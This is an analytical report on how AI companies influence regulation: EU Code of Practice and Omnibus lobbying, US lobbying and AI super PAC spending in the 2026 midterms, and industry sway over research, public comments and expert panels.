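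Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before anyone had seen the final text, so the final wording can't fully explain its decision. Meta still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Companies that signed got less paperwork and more legal certainty, though Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signing does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

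The Code may also have weakened an existing legal duty. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a model, but a member of Parliament complained that the Code allowed exceptions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

### The Omnibus

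The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In July 2025, European companies publicly asked for a pause. BeBeez reported that the signatories of one letter included Mistral's founder and firms such as Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. The Commission said at the time that it would not delay enforcement, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws.

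Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposal with what companies and trade groups had requested.

| Request | Who made it | Commission's proposal, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after technical standards are ready | DigitalEurope, a trade association; CCIA asked for a similar delay to the Act | A delay tied to the standards, with final deadlines |
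| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Not included |
| Stop registering systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | Dot Europe, a trade association | Included |
| Let developers use sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems | Google | Included, with conditions |
| Confirm that developers can train AI on personal data without consent | CCIA and DigitalEurope | Included in changes to data protection law, with a right to opt out |

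Parliament and the governments then amended the proposal. The final AI law took effect on 27 July 2026 and set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Besides loosening the rules, it banned AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The delay is close to what the trade associations wanted, but there was a practical case for it. European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Without them, a small maker of hiring software would have had to guess what level of accuracy the law required. But job applicants will wait another 16 months for the Act's protection against tools that reject them unfairly.

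Industry also helps write those standards. Only 9% of the members of the responsible committee came from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Companies could gain from a delay, so they had a motive to work slowly, but nobody has shown that they did. In 2026 the Ombudsman was examining how transparently the Commission develops AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

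Governments' worries about competitiveness were another cause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its regulations. In early 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies.

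Technology companies surely helped to create this mood. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Other industries lobbied too. The two groups concluded that it was mainly insurers who pushed for one of the changes to data protection law, a change that would make it easier for companies to automate decisions about people. Many of the businesses that gain from the delay to the high-risk rules are employers, banks and manufacturers rather than frontier developers.

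### Enforcement and the evidence of cause

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from their developers, test models itself, order a model off the market and impose fines. Meta and the US government had both sought a pause of the whole Act, so keeping this timetable was a clear defeat for them. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine had become public by early December 2026, but four months is a short time for such an investigation.

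Companies can still try to influence how the Commission uses its powers. In September 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy, after campaigners raised concerns about conflicts of interest, including his role as a company chairman (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The inquiry does not mean that he or the Commission did anything wrong.

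The change to the Code on discrimination is the best-documented link between a request and a result. The companies' wording survives and the next draft made the change they wanted, but this shows only that the request came first. There is evidence of close access and a shared position before the November 2023 reversal, but the governments also had their own reasons to back local companies. The Omnibus delay has so many plausible causes that nobody can say whether it would have happened without the lobbying.

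Industry did better when it had allies, such as European governments that wanted local AI companies, or manufacturers and banks that wanted more time. Frontier developers had fewer allies when they tried to avoid duties on their most powerful models, and they lost more often. In Europe, a company's stake in a rule predicted how hard it would lobby better than it predicted whether it would win.

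## Whether lobbying and election money decide US AI policy

In the United States, AI companies and their owners can spend without limit on lobbying and, through super PACs, on elections. Super PACs are committees that may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all broke their own lobbying records in 2026, and two networks of AI super PACs spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections. Yet the largest technology companies failed in their most ambitious campaign of these years, to stop states from regulating AI.

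### The size of the lobby

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 of 13,699 federal lobbyists, or 26%, worked on AI in 2025, up from 11% a few years earlier. The campaign group searched disclosure records and included anyone who reported lobbying on AI at least once that year. Someone who spent all of 2025 fighting state AI laws therefore counts the same as someone who raised AI once while lobbying about hospital payments.

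The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the tax-software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48), according to Public Citizen. Of the top 100 organizations, 91 were companies or business groups. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) also gives a total of 6,110 AI lobbyists for 2025, which probably counts some people several times, for example once for each client. Charities and civil rights groups lobby too, but Truthout found that those working on AI and national security typically spend a few hundred thousand dollars a year or less, while large companies spend millions.

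Companies report their lobbying costs every quarter. From July to September 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Particle News put lobbying spending for 2025 at $26.29 million for Meta, almost $5 million for Nvidia and just under $3 million for OpenAI. Meta's totals cover everything it lobbies on, including competition law and children's safety, so they overstate what it spends on AI lobbying.

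*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined lobbying spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million for the most recent quarter, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributed the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but that doesn't explain why the same filings would give two totals. POGO may have counted some spending twice by adding the fees that outside lobbying firms reported to company totals that normally already include them.

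A combined total also obscures the differences in what the companies want. Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips there. OpenAI lobbied that quarter on subjects including safety oversight and legal protection for competitors who share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. POGO noted that some of the companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

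The sums are small for companies of this size. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, which makes $5.64 million for the first nine months. That is about one dollar for every $5,900 of revenue. In the earlier illustration, lowering the chance of a costly rule by one percentage point was worth $140 million to a company's owners. If money could reliably buy that much influence, Anthropic and its competitors would probably spend far more.

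Companies can profit from lobbying that hardly ever decides the result, which helps explain why they lobby. In a 2016 study of energy companies, Karam Kang estimated that their lobbying spending changed a bill's chance of becoming law only very slightly, but still brought an average return of more than 130% because so much money depended on the bills.

Official figures also leave out some of the most effective lobbying. Federal law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who calls the president usually doesn't have to. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied him for months. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. The companies that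 wanted tighter controls lost that argument, at least until the push in Congress for new limits in November 2026.

### Officials with money or careers in AI

An official's own investments could affect policy without any lobbying. David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while keeping ties to the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. That November, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The White House had given him waivers, which allow officials to work on matters that affect their investments if ethics lawyers consider the conflict minor enough.

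The number of investments is weak evidence by itself, because many software companies now have some connection to AI. Sacks's views also fit his long-standing dislike of regulation, so his holdings may not have affected what he did. But the public has to trust the White House's judgement that they didn't.

In November 2026, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia shares linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Agents in his department, which controls chip exports, had spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling, but the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The House investigation had only just started (Lau et al.), so it is not yet evidence that Lutnick did anything wrong.

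Democrats also face questions about conflicts of interest. Nancy Pelosi, who asked for a veto of California's SB 1047, is married to an investor who has traded Nvidia shares and options. Her office has repeatedly said that she owns no shares and takes no part in his trades. The bill mainly regulated model developers, so any effect on Nvidia's profits would have been fairly indirect.

People also move between government and the AI industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who runs Trump's science office, was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Governments need people who understand AI, but companies also pay for connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked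 for a US senator earned 24% less when that senator left office, though their knowledge of the subject presumably hadn't changed.

### The campaign to override state laws

Companies that wanted a single national set of AI rules came closest to winning in 2025. In May, the House of Representatives voted, by a margin of one, to pass a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep this moratorium.

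Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors, children's groups and musicians who feared AI copies of their voices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that ten years was too long for a technology changing so fast. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The proposal had more support than the vote suggests. Senators had been negotiating a five-year version until the night before, and once those talks collapsed, even the moratorium's supporters had little reason to vote for a measure that was going to fail. Still, four of the world's richest companies had lost to a coalition with much less money. Many of the coalition's members were elected officials defending their own power to make laws, and they could reach senators without hiring lobbyists.

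That November, Republican leaders tried again to pre-empt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to use the annual defence bill but left pre-emption out of the final text. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

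An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it may discourage states from passing or keeping one. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Governor Jared Polis had asked legislators to revise the original law when he signed it.

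In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop HB 286, a bill on large AI developers by the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, winning 69.5% of the vote, Broadband Breakfast reported. He plans to bring the bill back.

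Trade groups have also lost in the states. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, but he signed it.

Congress returned to the subject that summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group said the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have prevented states from adding to developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

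After the elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill as a federal floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build new models. Keith reported that Fiefia, at a debate on 1 December, still objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

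Even the FRONTIER Act's original text might have let states limit what a company may train a chatbot to pursue. Such limits don't obviously belong to any of the three areas, and the bill expressly kept state laws that protect children. The ten-year moratorium would have threatened laws like California's much more.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Some of AI's owners also tried to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, the network that campaigns against a patchwork of state laws, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave it $50 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

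Brockman's donation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's calls for mandatory rules. The company replied that the couple gave the money in a personal capacity, though Brockman is one of its most senior leaders. He wrote in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", but the group he funded campaigned against the author of a state safety law.

Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a linked non-profit, on condition that none of Anthropic's money paid for election campaigns. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donations for elections.

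Published totals differ mainly because they measure different things.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on congressional primaries | Sledge |
| At least $54 million | All spending by Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | All spending by Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives another total, $79 million, for all AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests. Leading the Future spent about $27 million on primaries and $10 million on the general election. Some of the remaining $17 million or so in its total went to state contests, including more than $2 million for Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds. Staff costs and advertisements about AI in general probably account for much of the rest. Public First's total is harder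 to check because it comes from the group itself and is much larger than its recorded spending on primaries.

When NDTV Profit published its count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed had won, and two contests were undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's original AI law.

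Leading the Future's record looks less impressive in close races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, published on 13 November, White (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, taken together, won every race in which their candidates were clear favorites, but most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

### The Bores primary

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for both sides is $21.3 million, which leaves only about $13 million for Bores. Public First's figure may therefore include some costs that election records put elsewhere.

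Bores lost to Micah Lasher, even though his side had outspent Leading the Future by at least $5 million. Nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither side had spent this money. Lasher was a strong candidate who had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. He had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future still got a winner who supported AI rules.

The result doesn't show that Manhattan's voters wanted lighter regulation either. Moore noted in February that most of the network's advertisements about candidates did not mention AI, so a voter could turn against Bores without learning why an AI investor wanted him to lose.

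Leading the Future's victory also brought a backlash. Many OpenAI employees were angry, and the Brockmans dropped a plan to give another $25 million. In October the network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. According to Stan, Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

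### South Carolina and the Democratic wave

After the primaries, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

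Reports of how much AI-linked committees spent backing Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives the most complete total of the three. It combines spending by American Mission, which is Leading the Future's Republican arm, and Building the Future, a newer committee formally separate from Leading the Future. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported more than $2 million for American Mission alone. NDTV Profit's figure of $4.1 million may have left out some late spending.

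Graham lost on a very bad night for Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. In the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, including those Public First backed. A candidate's party therefore probably mattered more than their position on AI.

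But AI did matter to voters. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped decide important races. But people can oppose a data centre because it may raise their electricity bills, so the poll doesn't measure how many want limits on what AI systems are trained to do.

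### Musk, Meta and money without names

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than either network and about eight times what Leading the Future spent. In his biggest contest, he spent $205 million on a failed attempt to keep a Texas Senate seat Republican, according to The Straits Times. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that he spent $224 million on Republicans in Texas, a figure that may include other contests in the state.

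Musk owns a frontier developer, but he also has strong views on immigration, public spending and much else, so counting all his donations as AI money would be misleading. The same is true of Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, and of the Brockmans, who gave $50 million, half of it to a super PAC that supports Trump. A donor who wants a favourable AI policy may do better by pleasing the president than by helping dozens of members of Congress.

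Meta concentrated on the states, which pass most AI laws. By February 2026 it had set up political committees in California, Texas, Illinois and elsewhere, and planned to spend $65 million on candidates friendly to the industry. Totals for congressional races mostly exclude this money. Since a state legislative campaign often costs well under $1 million, Meta's spending could have more effect there than in a U.S. Senate race.

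Other spending is hard to trace. Both networks work with non-profits that don't have to name their donors, so the public knows about Anthropic's gift only because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised The Intercept's analysis. These companies hide who ultimately received the money, and a watchdog group has complained to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

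### What a win rate can and cannot measure

A super PAC can produce an excellent record without changing any results. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 30% chance. If its money makes no difference at all, it should still expect

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.30 ≈ 41

wins out of 48, which was Leading the Future's record on election night. The probabilities are invented, but the network did put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Public First's lower win rate might mean only that it chose harder races.

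Research on campaigns gives some reason to concentrate on primaries, as both networks did. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted voters. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact had more effect in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose their usual party.

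Donors might also back a safe candidate to get a meeting later. Kalla and Broockman tested this in an experiment published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, who had all donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials agreed to take part three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment didn't measure votes, but a company that can explain its problem to a senior official has an advantage over a constituent who meets an intern.

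Even grateful politicians may disagree with their donors. Donalds publicly supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates the network helped most, called for federal safeguards and said AI could "destroy our kids".

A super PAC can also stop a bill without spending any money, if a legislator fears being attacked over it. For example, a congresswoman might accept a one-point drop in her chance of re-election to pass an AI bill she believes in. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a super PAC will attack her over the bill, and that an attack would lower her chance of re-election by six points. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, so she drops the bill, and no election record will show that the threat was the reason.

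Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the large technology companies, believes Leading the Future was trying to intimidate legislators. On that view, the $8 million it spent against Bores was a warning to other politicians thinking of writing a similar law. If so, it was only partly effective. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost, and more than two dozen House members have since joined a new caucus on AI safety. But there is no way to know how many bills other members decided not to write out of caution.

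Voters can offset the threat. If their worries about AI mean that the same bill also gains the congresswoman one point, her expected loss falls to 0.2 points, and she goes ahead. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted after the elections that members would fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections and intends to campaign again in 2028, when voters may care less about AI.

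### Why money is better at stopping laws

*Behind closed doors* (Garlick, 2026) says political scientists still know little about how lobbyists influence legislation. The most thorough study of who wins is probably *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists had worked on in Washington. The side that spent more won only about half the time. After four years, policy had not changed on roughly 60% of the issues.

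Money looked so weak partly because the two sides were often evenly matched. A large company might have a small charity on its side and another large company against it. AI fits this pattern now that Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz support rival networks. Baumgartner and colleagues also pointed out that existing laws reflect earlier contests, which rich groups may have won. If an industry got favourable rules ten years ago and only has to defend them, a study of new proposals will underestimate its power.

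The link between donations and votes is similarly weak. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of how members of Congress voted, and in most of the tests donations had no clear effect. Members' parties, beliefs and constituents explained far more. Donors may have more influence earlier in the process, over which bills reach a vote or how a bill defines its terms, but these studies could not measure that.

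Baumgartner's finding that policy rarely changes helps explain the AI industry's mixed record. Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety, so companies that oppose federal rules need only keep things as they are. Pre-emption would require a new law, so the companies that want it have a harder job. They have failed in every session of Congress since 2025, despite the president's support. State legislators, by contrast, have passed many AI laws, and the industry has had to rely on weakening individual bills or asking governors for vetoes.

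The midterms made a federal safety law more likely, but a minority can still block one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56 seats in January 2027. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Opponents of a safety bill therefore need to persuade either 41 senators or Trump, but companies that want pre-emption will also need 60 votes.

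## Whether industry controls what officials know about AI

Legislators need evidence about AI to judge an AI bill, and the companies they would regulate hold much of it. A developer knows what data it used to train a model, which dangerous abilities it found in testing, and how heavily it rewarded the model for keeping users engaged. A legislator who wants to limit such rewards has no easy way to find out which companies use them. A company that controlled what officials learned could shape a law without buying election advertisements.

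Officials need the companies' help. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. Officials can't easily tell the two apart when nobody outside the industry can check the witnesses' claims.

### What experts thought in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when none of the US, the UK and the EU was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on and which solutions they consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence on academia in 10, and information management, mostly withholding important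 facts, in nine.

One expert complained that companies treated demographic variety in AI-generated text and pictures as the main test of ethics, and so drew attention away from jobs and inequality. The former staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details, where they knew far more than their critics. Another expert cited OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models as an example of withholding information.

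Companies also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. The former staffer thought this expertise sometimes made an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The technical staff may have shared their funders' views, or they may have understood the technology well enough to see which proposals would fail.

Despite these concerns, most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US policy. Their answers date from 2024. Since then, California's SB 53 has left large developers less room to withhold information, but AI lobbying has grown. Wei and colleagues also did not choose the experts at random or approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the list they showed the experts may have prompted some answers. The totals count how many experts thought a channel important and do not measure how far it changed any law.

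### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of industry influence. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks, and counted 249 instances.

The articles came from two very different samples. The team drew 25 at random from 100 news stories about regulation and industry influence that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team searched for these stories, kept those with headlines containing words such as "regulation", "antitrust" or the name of a large technology company, and then selected the ones relevant to AI regulation.

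| | Forum sample | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Articles** | 25 | 75 |
| **Instances of mechanisms** | 79 | 170 |
| **Instances per article** | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| **Articles that mention lobbying** | 40% | 3% |
| **Articles that mention officials moving to or from industry** | 24% | 5% |
| **Articles with no mechanism** | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying appeared about 13 times as often in articles that people had shared because they were worried about industry influence. The combined total of 249 is therefore a poor measure of how common these practices are, even in the news.

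The categories were also hard to apply. Two members of the team read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to correct oversights, but another team might well have reached different counts.

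Many of the mechanisms also fall well short of capture under the stricter definition, which requires a harmful policy caused by industry influence. The list includes "government adopting industry framing", which could cover a minister who sincerely believes that red tape slows growth. It also includes companies disregarding existing law, one of the most common mechanisms, but a company that breaches copyright hasn't necessarily influenced what any official thinks.

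Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. In a statement in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the team adds that it cannot show that attempts at capture have reduced citizens' influence. The researchers still urge policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency, which is a much stronger conclusion than their counts support.

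The study is more useful as a guide to the arguments officials meet in the press. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument for lighter rules, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or creates red tape (15). Birhane and colleagues also cite Hanna Barakat's 2024 analysis of AI coverage in The New York Times, where 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. Reporters may quote companies so often partly because companies launch the products that make the news.

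### What businesses put in writing

US federal agencies generally must invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finalizing it. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether businesses supplied more evidence than others in comments about AI.

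The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 dockets, the public files that agencies keep on a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and unreadable files, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length.

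| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to rely unusually heavily on their own work, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. Across all groups, 38 organisations made more than half of the self-citations, and 13 of those organisations were civil society groups.

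These results give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but they don't rule out influence through information. A developer could describe an unpublished safety test in detail without citing anything, and that might impress an official more than ten references to published papers. Businesses also sent more comments than any other group (709), so they could supply a lot of material in total even with fewer citations per comment. Their trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so a company may leave the detailed argument to its association. The business category also includes every kind of company that commented, not just AI developers.

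The study measured what commenters supplied, not whether it persuaded anyone. Many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule, so they have no outcome to compare. Evidence from earlier research on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more influence on final rules than others did. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. He thinks agencies often cite comments mainly to protect a rule from being overturned in court.

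### Who pays for AI research

Independent academics could correct a company's account of its own products, so it matters who pays them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from less than 2% around 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about 51% of the papers.

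Companies therefore pay directly for far less of this research than governments and charities do. But the count is a lower bound, because it includes only funders that authors chose to thank. It also misses papers that company employees wrote as part of their jobs without a separate grant, and it ends in 2022, before the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT. About 12% of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This may be because companies fund better work or have more computing power to offer.

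Funding can affect what officials hear even if no researcher is dishonest. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry groups can support people whose sincere beliefs "happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Suppose five researchers think a kind of chatbot harms teenagers and five think it doesn't. A company gives data and money to the second group, who then publish two papers each while the others publish one each. An official who reads all 15 papers will find two-thirds of them reassuring, although the researchers are evenly divided.

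The best data on hidden ties concern social media rather than AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading scientific journals. They counted any funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that fell within the journal's disclosure period. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have discovered a link to industry from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

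Policy documents cited the papers with industry ties more often than the others. Ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. If funding pushes researchers towards studying users' behaviour, legislators will learn less about the effects of a company's own design choices, which they would need to know to write a rule on objectives.

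Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that the money caused this pattern, because researchers who wanted to study the platforms' design may never have sought industry support. They also counted having co-written a paper with a company's employee in the previous five years as a tie, even if the new paper concerned another company's product. Some authors probably didn't consider that a conflict. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), the same group noted that scientists generally know to report payments and shares but vary in whether they report past funding or special access to data. They suggested that journals audit old papers for undisclosed interests and that reporters routinely ask scientists whether they have taken industry money.

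### Conflicts of interest among advisers and evaluators

Governments also turn to expert panels, whose value depends on their independence. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which has forty experts, published its first report in 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave, and that it published no declarations of its members' interests. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do.

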